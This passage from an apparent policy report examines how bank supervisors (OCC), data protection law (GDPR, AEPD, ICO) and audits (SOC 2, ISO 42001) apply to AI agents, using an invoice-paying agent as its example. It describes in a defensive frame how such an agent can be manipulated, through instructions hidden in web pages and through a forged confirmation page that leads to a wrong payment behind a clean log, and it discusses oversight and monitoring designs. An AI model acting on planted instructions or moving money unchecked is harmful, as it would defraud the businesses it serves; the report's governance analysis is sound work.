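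Harker's position on authority is hard to fault, since a bank that let an agent send money to a criminal could not excuse itself by pointing out that SR 26-2 excludes agents. But American Banker has the better argument on method. A general duty to control payments requires somebody to check a change in a supplier's account number, whoever or whatever makes the change, without specifying how many test invoices are enough or whether to repeat the tests when the vendor updates the model.

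The general authority may also have become harder to use. According to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*, the two agencies introduced standards that focus examiners on material financial risks instead of concerns about process and documentation. That change makes sense if examiners had been spending their time on paperwork, but the early signs of trouble with agents are likely to be process problems, such as a login with too many permissions or a log that nobody reads. An agent may repeat the same mistake for months before the financial loss is large enough to count as material.

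### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for examiners, announced in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). According to a footnote, the principles in the April guidance apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so the new framework is more applicable to those that are. This division is incomplete because only the OCC issued the framework, whereas all three agencies issued the April guidance. The OCC does not expect banks to assess their own AI use against the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

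The OCC describes sixteen components, each an area of control that AI may affect, and groups them under six pillars. Two components appear under two pillars each. The questions in the table's last column are illustrations for the invoice agent and do not come from the OCC.

| Pillar | Components | A question about the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May it change a supplier's bank details, or only report that they have changed? |
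| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What is the largest payment it could send to the wrong account? |
| Control | Human approval or monitoring; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Which actions wait for an employee, and what else does its login permit? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human approval or monitoring; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who is accountable for it, and how soon would that person notice several bad payments? |
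| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | How can the bank stop it, and who pays suppliers in the meantime? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | What evidence, apart from the agent's own log, shows that the controls work? |

The common principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify a system by those consequences, by the degree of human oversight and by what the OCC calls "transfer of agency", roughly how much deciding and acting the bank has handed over. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. The April guidance gives sophistication more weight because it treats a model's inherent risk as rising with its complexity, although the bank also considers how much depends on the model.

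A rough calculation supports the OCC's view that a simple payment agent could be riskier than an advanced drafting model. Suppose a plain script makes 200 payments a week, averaging $4,000, and sends one in a thousand to the wrong account. The expected loss is $800 a week if the bank recovers nothing. A drafting model could make mistakes in 20 of 200 memos, a hundred times the script's error rate, yet an employee could correct them in an hour or two. This assumes the employee reads the drafts. If staff copy them unread into letters to customers, the model has more influence than its permissions suggest, which is why the degree of oversight belongs among the factors.

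A fixed rule-based payment script falls outside the April guidance because no statistical or economic theory underlies it. The November framework, however, calls such a program an "agent" and uses it as an example of high risk. A bank's technology department may consider the script ordinary software and never mention it to the people who oversee AI. Asking each department to list everything that can move money would be a safer way to find these programs than asking it to list its AI.

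The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and it does not require banks to define a separate AI risk appetite (how much AI risk they are willing to accept). It reasons that AI creates or changes risks that banks already manage. If the invoice agent pays a fraudster, the bank suffers an operational loss, just as it would if a clerk had made the payment. If the agent pays a company under sanctions, the bank has a compliance problem. The people who understand fraud and sanctions should therefore handle these problems, rather than an AI committee with little experience of either.

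The drawback appears when many systems share a weakness. For conventional models, the Federal Reserve's text recommends assessing risk in aggregate as well as model by model, because several models may rely on the same data or assumptions. The November framework explicitly avoids implying that banks must add up AI risk. Yet a bank could easily have a dozen agents in different departments that run on one vendor's language model and could all fail after the same update. The framework does address this indirectly. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank's internal reports may include concentrations. A bank that reports them will see the shared dependence, but the OCC doesn't require banks to do so.

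### The invoice agent at a bank

Suppose the firm with 200 invoices a week is a large national bank, and the agent pays the bank's own suppliers. To apply the April guidance, the bank would first have to decide what "the model" is. The most useful thing to examine is the whole system, including its memory and permissions. The vendor built the language model for general use, and it can't pay anybody until the bank connects it to tools. Examining the language model together with its instructions would still leave out the login and the payment system's limits, which affect how much damage an error can do. But the whole system isn't a model in the guidance's sense, because it produces a changed record, a payment and a letter, not a quantitative estimate. The footnote excludes the agent anyway, but even without it, much of the guidance would have fitted the agent poorly.

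Parts of the workflow may still fall under the April guidance. At step 4, when the agent notices that the bank details have changed, it might call a conventional statistical model to estimate the probability of fraud. That model is neither generative nor agentic, so the guidance covers it if it is complex enough. The bank could then validate the fraud score carefully without validating the process that uses it. Replacing a clerk with an agent also changes how the score is used. A clerk who saw a middling score might have phoned the supplier, but the agent may continue whenever the score is below a threshold. The Federal Reserve's text recommends considering further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original application, and this change is a good reason to do so.

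Checking each data source separately would also miss differences in what the sources mean by the same term. Cognitive World's *Agentic AI Fails in the Layer SR 26-2 Left to You* describes a hypothetical agent that moves a bank's cash using four systems, each with its own definition of "available". The treasury department counts money as available if the bank has not pledged it elsewhere. The risk department also applies a daily limit, the ledger's definition depends on when transactions settle, and the reporting system has its own eligibility test. Each definition is correct for its own purpose, but the agent has to combine them into one before it transfers anything. An experienced employee could get this wrong too, but a validator should still test how the agent does it. For the invoice agent, the equivalent term is "approved supplier", which may mean one thing to the purchasing department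 and another to the people who screen payments.

A validator could still use the old methods with some changes. To assess conceptual soundness, the validator would ask whether the workflow's design makes sense, much as they would ask whether the formula behind a credit score does. The bank can't inspect how a vendor's language model reaches its answers, but it can ask whether one agent should read emails from strangers, change account numbers and schedule payments. Most accountants would say no, because companies have long had different people maintain supplier records and release payments, so that one dishonest or deceived employee cannot do both. Harker's case for existing tools is strong here, because a validator can see the flaw without any theory of AI.

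Testing is harder. The validator could give the agent old invoices in a copy of the bank's systems, add forged ones, and run each several times because the agent may behave differently on each attempt. To be 95% confident that the agent sends fewer than one payment in 1,000 to a wrong account, the bank would need about 3,000 test cases with no such errors, assuming errors are independent. Collecting that many invoices would take 15 weeks. Artificial invoices would be quicker to produce, but the result would depend on how well the testers anticipated criminals' tricks.

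Outcomes analysis would also be less reliable for the agent's payments than for loans. A missed loan payment appears in the bank's records within weeks. A supplier who never received a payment will complain, perhaps after a month or two, but one whom the bank paid twice may not, so a bank that counted only complaints could underestimate how often the agent overpays. The bank would have to look for such errors itself, for instance by comparing its payments with suppliers' statements.

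### Choosing a risk tier

The examiner framework includes an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster lists the factors that a bank may consider when it classifies a use, and some would put the invoice agent in a higher tier than others. The agent has a great deal of autonomy, has broad permissions and depends on a vendor's model. A bank can cancel a scheduled payment but may never recover one that has gone through. One wrong account number at step 6 also affects every later payment to that supplier. On the other hand, the agent makes no decisions about customers, and the amounts are small for a large bank. At an average of $4,000, the invoices total about $41.6 million a year, which is less than 0.1% of the assets of a $50 billion bank.

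The agent as described belongs near the top of the scale. The possible consequences depend on the largest payment it can make and how many payments it can make before somebody stops it. The average invoice is a poor guide to them, because an attacker who controls the agent would not ask for an average amount. An examiner who focuses mainly on what is material to the whole bank could reasonably place the agent in the middle.

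The bank can lower the risk without changing the language model. It could let the agent prepare changes to bank details but require an employee to confirm each one by calling a number already on file. It could also have the payment system reject any payment above $10,000 from the agent's login. With both limits in place, a lower tier would be defensible. If the agent only drafted the forms and a clerk submitted them, it would resemble the OCC's drafting model. Classifying systems by consequence and transfer of agency has the practical advantage of helping managers see which permissions make a system risky and remove them.

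### What remains a matter of judgement

Much of what the framework describes is optional. A bank "may" document what its agent is for, and controls "could" become stricter. This suits a document that examiners will use at very different banks, but it leaves examiners to decide most of the hard cases, including whether the people supervising an agent have any real control over it. In Morrison Foerster's summary of the framework, control by a human on the loop means actively monitoring the agent, with both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. The Friday summary does not meet this standard. The bank would probably meet it if it held every payment until the next afternoon and an employee reviewed the list each morning.

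Having an employee approve each payment beforehand would formally meet the definition of a human in the loop. But Anthropic's testers stopped few dangerous commands when they had to approve many requests, so an examiner has good reason to ask for evidence that the employee sometimes refuses. A bank could provide this by placing a few fake invoices in the queue each month and counting how many the employee catches. The framework lets a bank consider the volume of work when deciding how closely people should be involved, but the examiner must judge how many approvals are too many for one person to consider properly.

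Retesting after changes is just as difficult. The framework suggests assessing a system before deployment and again after a material change. For a credit score, that is usually a new formula or a new group of borrowers, but for an agent it could be a vendor update, a reworded instruction, another tool or a rule the agent has stored in its memory. Okamoto and colleagues found that apparently minor details in a prompt could greatly alter whether some models obeyed a rule, so a bank can't safely assume that a small edit has a small effect. But if every edit required another 3,000 test cases, the bank would never finish testing. A reasonable compromise is to run a short set of the most dangerous cases after every edit and save the full test for a new model or new permissions. The bank will not always know when to run the short set, because it doesn't control the vendor's updates and may hear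 about them late, if at all.

The framework recognises that ordinary validation needs adjusting. According to Morrison Foerster, the scope, frequency and independence of the checks may depend on a system's potential consequences, how fast it changes, how much its behaviour varies between runs, and whether the bank relies on an outside model that its vendor keeps updating. It is sensible to make the frequency flexible, but relaxing independence is more doubtful, because the team that built the invoice agent is also the most likely to trust it. This hardly matters for a low-risk drafting tool, but before an agent can change bank details, somebody outside the team that built it should try to make it pay the wrong account.

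For monitoring, the framework covers both average results and rare events that could cause material harm, and the invoice agent can do well on one and badly on the other. An agent that misfiles one log entry in fifty has a higher error rate than one that handles 9,999 invoices correctly and then sends $2 million to a fraudster, so an examiner who looks only at monthly accuracy would prefer the second agent. The bank would do better to report wrong payments and changed bank details separately from clerical errors, and to show the largest single loss beside the average, although the OCC does not prescribe any particular measure.

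## Data protection law: controllers and processors

Bank guidance mainly covers losses a bank might suffer. The invoice agent also handles personal information, such as the name and phone number of whoever sends a supplier's invoices. In the European Union, firms' use of that information is governed by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, several years before companies began to use agents built on language models. Its rules are based on the assumption that one party gives instructions and another carries them out.

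### Controllers, processors and instructions

A controller determines the purposes and means of using personal data, roughly why and how it is used. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. When an employer sends a payroll company a list of staff and salaries and gets payslips back, the employer is the controller and the payroll company is the processor. These legal roles follow the processing-service model. The employer knows what data it handed over, the payroll company follows instructions, and somebody can check the payslips.

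Article 28 requires a contract between the two parties and lets the processor use the data only on the controller's documented instructions. When the service ends, the processor must delete or return the data. It may pass work to another company, known as a sub-processor, only with the controller's written authorisation. That authorisation can be general, but then the processor must tell the controller about each new sub-processor and give it the chance to object. Under Article 28(10), a processor that determines the purposes and means itself counts as a controller for that use. If the payroll company used the salaries to compile and sell a pay survey, it would have a controller's full duties for the survey.

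Guidelines issued in 2021 by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, allow a processor to choose practical details such as software. But the controller must decide the "essential means", including which data the processor uses, whose data it is, how long the processor keeps it and what kinds of recipients get it. A payroll company rarely has to choose recipients, but an agent chooses one whenever it picks an outside service to query.

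Three other parts of the GDPR matter for agents. Purpose limitation requires a firm to collect personal data for specific purposes and not to reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. The controller must complete a data protection impact assessment, which analyses the risks to people, before any processing that is likely to put them at high risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent.

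### The Spanish authority's starting point

On 18 February 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, a 71-page guide to how these rules apply to agents. According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, the AEPD was the first European authority to publish such detailed guidance on the subject.

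The AEPD worries that merely mentioning agents creates a "technological fog" around familiar questions. Its example is an agent that notices a trip in an employee's calendar, compares hotels, checks the weather and the news, and buys the tickets. Companies used to give this job to an office assistant or a travel agency. The AEPD would first ask what the law required in those cases, because the purpose and the necessary data are the same whoever books the trip, and then consider what the agent adds.

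The same reasoning settles most of the roles:

- If the agent runs entirely on the company's own machines, there is only the controller to consider.
- An outside service that supplies impersonal facts, such as exchange rates, and cannot link the request to a user has no role under data protection law.
- A service that receives personal data to do part of the job, such as translating a letter, is a processor. So is a company that provides the whole agent as a service.
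- Some outside organisations are controllers themselves. When a clinic's agent sends treatment details to an insurer, for example, both the clinic and the insurer are controllers.

Comparing an agent to a human assistant is useful because it stops a company from treating the agent as the responsible party, but the comparison fits less well where their behavior differs. An assistant does not send the full text of every email to a language model company, and would probably notice that an instruction hidden in a hotel's web page had not come from the boss. Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026), a law firm's note, therefore stresses that adding an agent will often change the processing enough to require reassessing compliance. This is compatible with the AEPD's own position that if an agent uses the same data and services as the clerk it replaced, the company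 needs no new legal basis but must still assess the risks again. A full impact assessment is not always mandatory, though a company that already has one should review it.

### One employee's data in nine steps

Suppose Maria Keller, who works in a supplier's accounts office, emails an invoice to the firm that uses the invoice agent. The firm rents the agent from a vendor, which rents a language model from another company. The firm is a controller at every step. The table shows the likely roles of everyone else, though the contracts and facts could change some of them.

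| Step | Keller's data | Other parties and their likely roles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the email | Name, phone number, anything else she wrote | Her employer: separate controller. Email host and agent vendor: processors. Model company: sub-processor |
| 2. Extracts the invoice | Her name as the contact | Agent vendor: processor. Model company: sub-processor |
| 3. Finds the order | Earlier orders that name her | Host of the purchasing system: processor |
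| 4. Notices new bank details | Possibly a suspicion that she is an impostor | Agent vendor: processor. Model company: sub-processor |
| 5. Looks for confirmation | Her name, if the agent searches for it | Search tool under contract: processor. Public register or ordinary search engine: separate controller |
| 6. Updates the record | Her name beside the new account | Host of the accounting system: processor |
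| 7. Schedules the payment | Perhaps her name in the reference | Bank: separate controller |
| 8. Writes to the supplier | Her name and whatever the letter says about her | Email host: processor. Her employer: separate controller |
| 9. Logs the case | Potentially all of the above | Agent vendor: processor, but controller for any use of its own |

The account number belongs to Keller's employer, so it isn't her personal data. If she were self-employed and the account were hers, it would be.

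The other party's role is hardest to settle in advance at step 5, because it depends on which service the agent picks and what it sends. If the agent looks up the company's registration number in a way that identifies nobody, the service may have no role. If it pastes Keller's email into a free translation website, the firm has given her data to a company with which it has no Article 28 contract, possibly without anyone at the firm noticing. The AEPD points out that calls to outside services are in effect partial outputs that the user may never see. A payroll company returns its output to the employer, but the agent's first output about Keller may be a search query logged by an outside service.

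### Broad goals and thin instructions

"Clear this week's invoices" is a good instruction for an employee, but it lacks detail as a documented instruction under Article 28, because the vendor can't tell from it which of Keller's details the agent may use or who may receive them. The contract can add detail, but its drafters have to foresee the agent's choices. *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, suggests that companies may need to update their processor agreements, especially where agents choose tools or sources on their own.

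The agent cannot be the controller. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of a January 2026 report on agents, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) rejects treating agents as legal entities, even though organisations may try to blame them for errors. That leaves the firm and the vendor. If the agent sends Keller's name to an unexpected service to check the invoice, it is still serving the firm's purpose, so the firm probably remains the controller, although the vendor may have gone beyond its instructions. If the vendor keeps her emails to train its next model, it does so for its own purpose, and Article 28(10) makes it a controller.

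The vendor's role is less clear if it designs its agent to prefer its own search service, which keeps every query. Each search then helps the firm pay an invoice and also gives the vendor data. The AEPD mentions Article 28 but doesn't discuss when such a design would turn a processor into a controller.

Vendors do have purposes of their own. On 4 December 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the lead EU supervisor for several global technology companies, reported after recent talks about agents that several companies had planned to train models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private messages (DPC, 2026). It told them that this would break the GDPR, and they promised not to do it. The DPC was also concerned about people who write to an agent's user and probably don't know about the agent. Its statement is about private communications, which may not include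 a company's invoice mailbox, but Keller is in much the same position.

A firm can make its instructions more specific by narrowing its purposes. The ICO warns that organisations may define purposes so broadly that they cover anything an agent might do, and advises setting a specific purpose for each stage of processing. For example, "managing business relationships" would permit almost any use of Keller's data. If the purpose is instead "confirming that a change of bank details is genuine", the firm can decide that the agent probably needs her phone number but does not need her social media profile.

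### Memory

The AEPD distinguishes the working memory an agent uses to do its tasks from the logs people use to check on the agent. Working memory can include facts about people, records of past cases and rules for doing a task. A company can keep it all in one store and let the agent pick out what seems relevant, or divide it by purpose, case and user.

Suppose at step 4 the agent noted that Keller's messages might be fraudulent. The new bank account turned out to be genuine, but the note remained. A year later she applies for a job at the firm, whose personnel department uses the same agent to sort applications. The agent retrieves the note. The firm collected that information to pay invoices, so using it to judge an applicant would breach purpose limitation. The note is also wrong, which breaches the GDPR's accuracy principle. If the agent then rejected Keller with no human involvement,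 Article 22 would probably apply as well, though it did not apply to paying her employer's invoice.

Dividing the memory by purpose would have prevented this. The AEPD also suggests expiry dates, automatic checks for outdated entries, and switching off storage for risky subtasks, which it distinguishes from prompting the agent to ignore what it has stored. The distinction matters because the models that Okamoto and colleagues tested did not reliably follow written rules. If Keller asks the firm to erase her data, it will have to search its memory stores and logs, and possibly its vendors' logs.

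Logs let a company trace errors, but a language model that serves several departments can accumulate a record of everyone those departments deal with. The AEPD recommends that shared components store little or no content and that the company keep separate logs for each purpose. This reduces the number of places that hold Keller's emails, but it also leaves investigators with fewer independent records to compare with the firm's own after a wrong payment.

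### The rule of 2

For a minimum safeguard, the AEPD borrows a rule from browser security that several authors, including some at Meta, have adapted for agents. The "rule of 2" concerns three properties:

1. The agent processes input that nobody has verified as safe.
2. It can reach sensitive information.
3. It takes actions automatically.

An agent should have at most two of these three properties. They are close to the combination Willison warned about, but the third covers any automatic action, such as changing a record, as well as sending information out.

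The invoice agent has all three properties, so the AEPD would not allow it as described. The firm could fix this by requiring a person to approve every action, or by accepting invoices only through a portal that verifies the sender and checks the content. Denying the agent access to sensitive information would also fix it, but is not workable because the agent needs suppliers' bank details.

The rule is a useful test because a manager can apply it in a few minutes without understanding how language models work. It offers less protection against ordinary lies. If an employee believes a message that contains a false account number but no hidden command, and approves the change, the firm can lose the money despite following the rule. The AEPD treats the rule as a starting point focused on cybersecurity. An agent could satisfy it while collecting far too much data or relying on outdated information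 about people.

### Approvals and step limits

The AEPD recommends checkpoints before actions that are high-impact, irreversible or unusual. Its examples include editing sensitive data, making payments and sending communications, which correspond to steps 6, 7 and 8 of the invoice workflow. Checking these three steps for 200 invoices a week would require 600 approvals. At 30 seconds each, they would take five hours, compared with 15 hours for reviewing every step.

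Five hours is manageable, but the AEPD also says the approver needs the authority to change the outcome, relevant training, freedom from pressure, adequate information and enough time for each decision. Thirty seconds is hardly enough to phone a supplier about a new bank account. A sensible firm would spend most of the five hours on step 6 and let the agent send routine acknowledgements without approval. For processes that greatly affect people's rights, the AEPD suggests that two people check the result. It also recommends regular audits of whether human supervision works, and warns companies not to blame the supervisor for a badly designed process.

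Limits on the number of steps get much less attention. The AEPD mentions "hard step limits" in a heading, but the text below it describes only circuit breakers, which stop an agent automatically when they detect an endless loop, a departure from its goal or unusually large transfers of data. It gives no maximum number of steps. A firm whose agent normally processes an invoice in nine steps could reasonably make it stop and ask after 20. This would limit how far an agent could carry Keller's details from site to site, but it would not have prevented PocketOS's data loss, which took a single request.

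### The UK report and later guidance

The ICO published its report a month before the Spanish regulator, the AEPD, published its guidance, and the two documents have different legal weight. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the ICO expressly did not intend its report as guidance or formal regulatory expectations. The ICO lists the difficulty of determining who is a controller and who is a processor among the new risks of agents, whereas the AEPD assigns roles case by case, which makes its guidance more useful to a firm drafting a contract.

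The ICO is stronger on purposes and more candid about supervision. It doubts that organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents effectively, and suggests they may need other agents to do it. It also puts more responsibility on suppliers, because members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to govern an agent.

UK law on automated decisions has also moved away from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed some restrictions, according to Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI*, but the ICO still expects organisations to tell people about important automated decisions, provide meaningful human intervention and let people contest the result.

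The EDPB does not appear to have issued guidelines on agents. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted for consultation in July, call for a case-by-case analysis of who is a controller or processor, but they concern the collection of training data. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the board promised to issue joint guidelines with the European Commission in 2026 on how data protection law fits with the EU AI Act.

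Other bodies have gone further. The Council of Europe, whose members extend well beyond the EU, drafted privacy guidelines that cover chatbot memory and agents, and planned to adopt them in November (Rijo, 2026, *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*). The AEPD returned to the subject in the autumn, advising that agents be given limited permissions (Hennis, 2026, *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques*). More enforcement is likely, since the Irish regulator expects more cases involving agents (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*).

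### Whether the existing law is enough

The Spanish and UK regulators both apply existing law to agents, which suggests that the law can already deal with them. A good argument for this is that roles under the GDPR depend on what each party does, so they can adapt to a new technology without an amendment. Keller can complain to the firm about whatever the agent did with her data, and the firm can't defend itself by saying that the software chose to do it.

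This is convincing about liability but less so about prevention. A small firm usually has to accept a large vendor's standard terms. The AEPD acknowledges that online service providers change their terms unilaterally and sometimes change the service without notice. It wants controllers to keep reviewing these changes and suggests using an agent to do so. That may work for a company with lawyers to read the agent's findings. Suppliers can also fall outside the GDPR's two roles. A developer that sells an agent for customers to run on their own machines, and never handles their data, is neither controller nor processor, even if the agent's poor design causes a breach.

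The AEPD demands that controllers document their data flows, including the third parties behind each system and their roles. A more practical objection is that this may seem impossible if the agent chooses the flows during the task. The AEPD concedes that an agent can take a different path on each run, which makes advance checks fragile.

If the agent can use 12 outside services at step 5 and consults up to three different ones per invoice, there are 12 + (12 × 11) + (12 × 11 × 10) = 1,464 possible sequences. The firm doesn't need to document every sequence. It can document the 12 services, decide what data each may receive, and block everything else. The AEPD recommends such lists of permitted services, along with controls on the content of each request. If the company register accepts only a registration number from the agent, Keller's name can't reach it by that route. The firm can also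 fix the main steps in advance and let the agent work out only the details, as the AEPD suggests a law firm might do with the stages of a court case.

The list makes the agent less flexible, because the agent will have to stop and ask when it meets a supplier from a country whose register is not on it. That is a minor drawback for paying invoices, but it may defeat the purpose of open-ended research, since an agent that compiles a report may consult hundreds of websites. The AEPD warns that research agents without controls could gather scattered personal data into detailed files on individuals. For open-ended research, the objection is largely right, and a company would do better to keep personal data out of the searches than to pretend it has mapped them.

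Records made during the task can fill part of the gap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes "decision–action lineage", an auditable record that runs from the source data to the action and its effects and includes every handoff between agents. Firms have a legal reason to keep a record like this, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that people who ask who received their data are generally entitled to the recipients' identities, not just categories such as "service providers". With such a record, the firm could tell Keller which websites had received her phone number, though it might not be able to get them to delete the number.

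## Audits and certificates: SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

A firm that rents its invoice agent can rarely inspect the vendor's systems, so its purchasing department usually asks for evidence that an outsider has inspected them. This evidence is a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or both. SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) comes from the American accounting profession and predates agents built on language models. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for organisations that develop or use AI.

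### What a SOC 2 report covers

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the SOC 2 criteria, and certified public accountants (CPAs) use them to examine service organisations, which are companies that handle data for other companies. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* gives cloud providers and payroll processors as examples. The invoice agent's vendor, a processor under the GDPR, would be another.

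A SOC 2 examination must cover security, and the service organisation can choose to add any of availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers how well the controls worked over a period, commonly six to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results.

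Processing integrity is the category that comes closest to asking whether an agent does its job properly. Many vendors leave it out, so a buyer should check whether the report includes it. The AICPA's definition is that processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, and five criteria spell this out:

1. **Objectives:** the organisation defines the data it processes and specifies what the service should do.
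2. **Inputs:** it controls the completeness and accuracy of what enters the system.
3. **Processing:** it has controls to make the processing meet the specification.
4. **Outputs:** it delivers results completely, accurately and on time.
5. **Storage:** it keeps inputs, work in progress and results complete and accurate.

A payroll company can meet most of this with simple checks. It can compare the number of payslips with the employer's staff list, recalculate a few of the payslips, and check that the payments add up to the amount it took from the employer's account.

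The same checks are hard to design for the invoice agent. "Clear this week's invoices" is vague as a specification, just as it was vague as a documented instruction. Nobody has a list to check the web pages the agent finds at step 5 against, and the agent's outputs are spread across three systems.

The vendor writes the objectives, and the auditor judges the rest against them. If the vendor promises only to process invoices according to the customer's settings, it may keep that promise even when its agent pays a fraudster.

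### Subcontractors and customers

The vendor probably rents a language model from one company and servers from another. Auditors call these companies subservice organisations. Under the inclusive method, the report describes their controls and the auditor tests them. Under the carve-out method, which is more common, the report names the services they provide and the controls the vendor expects them to have, but the auditor doesn't test those controls. A buyer could therefore receive a clean report on an invoice agent even though the audit excluded the language model. The buyer would also need the model company's own report, which may have a carve-out too.

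A report can also rely on controls at the customer. A typical list of these controls requires customers to keep their passwords and keys safe, remove the accounts of staff who leave and review results. The auditor's opinion assumes that customers do these things. Suppose the vendor's list includes "the customer reviews changes to supplier bank details before payment". The firm has only the Friday summary, so the control that the vendor's report depends on doesn't exist, yet the firm may believe that the report covers the risk. Somebody at the firm has to read the list and assign each item to a named person.

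### A wrong payment with a clean log

Suppose a criminal has broken into a supplier's mailbox and put up a web page in the supplier's name. The criminal sends a genuine-looking invoice that lists a new bank account. The agent then works through its nine steps.

| Step | What the log shows | Why the entry looks sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email received from the supplier's usual address | The address is real |
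| 2 | Invoice for $4,000 extracted | The figures match the attachment |
| 3 | Matching order found | The order exists, and the firm hasn't paid it |
| 4 | Change of bank details noticed | The agent detected the change correctly |
| 5 | New account confirmed on a web page | The page does show that account number |
| 6 | Supplier record updated | The agent's login permits this |
| 7 | Payment scheduled | The amount matches the order and is within the limit |
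| 8 | Letter sent to the supplier | It went to the address on file, where the criminal read it |
| 9 | Case logged | No entry is missing |

The $4,000 goes to the criminal even though every entry is complete, accurate and authorised. The agent erred at step 5 by accepting a web page as adequate confirmation, which no specification ruled out.

Testing a sample of payments probably wouldn't reveal the problem. At 200 invoices a week, the agent handles 10,400 a year. If one in 1,000 is paid to the wrong account, there are about ten wrong payments a year, and a random sample of 25 has only a 2.5% chance of including one. Even if the sample did include one, its log would look much like the other 24.

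A clerk might have fallen for the same trick, and SOC 2 was not designed to detect lies. But companies often require clerks to phone the supplier on a number already on file, and an auditor can test whether they did. An agent follows such a procedure only if somebody has built it in.

### Whether SOC 2 has criteria for AI

SOC 2 has no AI-specific criteria in force as of early December 2026, but the AICPA has proposed changes. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the draft published in October adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, training data, disclosure of AI-generated outputs, and the risks of automated decisions. Comments close on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the changes, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although auditors may adopt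 them earlier.

Points of focus describe matters that an organisation's controls might address. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, an accounting firm's note on an earlier revision, explains that the controls don't have to address every one. The organisation and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet each criterion. If that approach continues, an organisation could meet the 2027 criteria without a specific control against prompt manipulation.

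In November the AICPA opened another consultation, on how service organisations describe their systems in SOC 2 reports (*AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). This may matter as much to buyers of agents, because an auditor's opinion on "the system" is of little use if the description leaves out which tools the agent can call and what its login permits.

The AICPA also has a quicker route. In October it launched an assurance certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the certification as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for agents. AIUC-1 has controls in six domains and, unlike an ordinary SOC 2 examination, requires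 technical tests of the system as well as an independent audit. This is an improvement for someone buying an agent, but the certification is a separate, voluntary product, and a customer whose contract requires only "a SOC 2 report" won't receive it.

The quality of SOC 2 reports also varies. In the Journal of Accountancy, members of the AICPA's SOC 2 working group complain about software vendors that promise results within weeks or even hours, and about reports that are identical except for the client's logo. These critics work for firms that lose business to cheaper competitors, but a buyer can easily check a report for signs of copying. A report on an agent that never mentions tool permissions, memory or prompt injection probably came from a template for ordinary software.

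### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 takes the method of older ISO standards on quality and information security and applies it to AI. The certificate covers an organisation's management system, not its products. This system consists of the policies, responsibilities and routines the organisation uses to run its AI work. A certificate normally lasts three years after the initial outside audit, with a smaller audit each year.

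To get a certificate, the invoice agent's vendor would have to carry out three exercises. In the *risk assessment*, it identifies what could go wrong, such as a payment to a fraudster, estimates how likely and how serious this is, and compares the result with its own risk criteria. In the *risk treatment*, it selects controls and checks them against the 38 in the standard's Annex A to make sure it hasn't missed any it needs. It records its choices in a statement of applicability, with reasons for including or excluding each control, and management accepts the remaining risk. In the *impact assessment*, it considers the consequences for people outside the organisation. For example, a wrongly blocked payment costs the vendor almost nothing, but could leave a small supplier unable to pay its staff.

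The vendor must repeat these exercises at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. The standard doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, so a vendor that decided to tolerate one wrong payment in 1,000 and properly documented that decision could conform.

Two groups of controls in Annex A are particularly relevant to agents. Group A.9, on the use of AI systems, requires the organisation to set processes and objectives for responsible use and to keep to each system's intended use and documentation. Keeping to an intended use is easier with a credit-scoring system than with an agent, which can combine permitted tools in ways that nobody listed. Group A.10, on third parties and customers, requires the organisation to allocate responsibilities among itself, its partners, suppliers and customers, check that what suppliers provide fits its own approach to AI, and consider what its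 customers need. The vendor would therefore have to settle who deals with errors in the language model it rents, but the standard gives it no right to test that model or to hear about updates in advance. The vendor's certificate also does not cover how the firm itself uses the agent.

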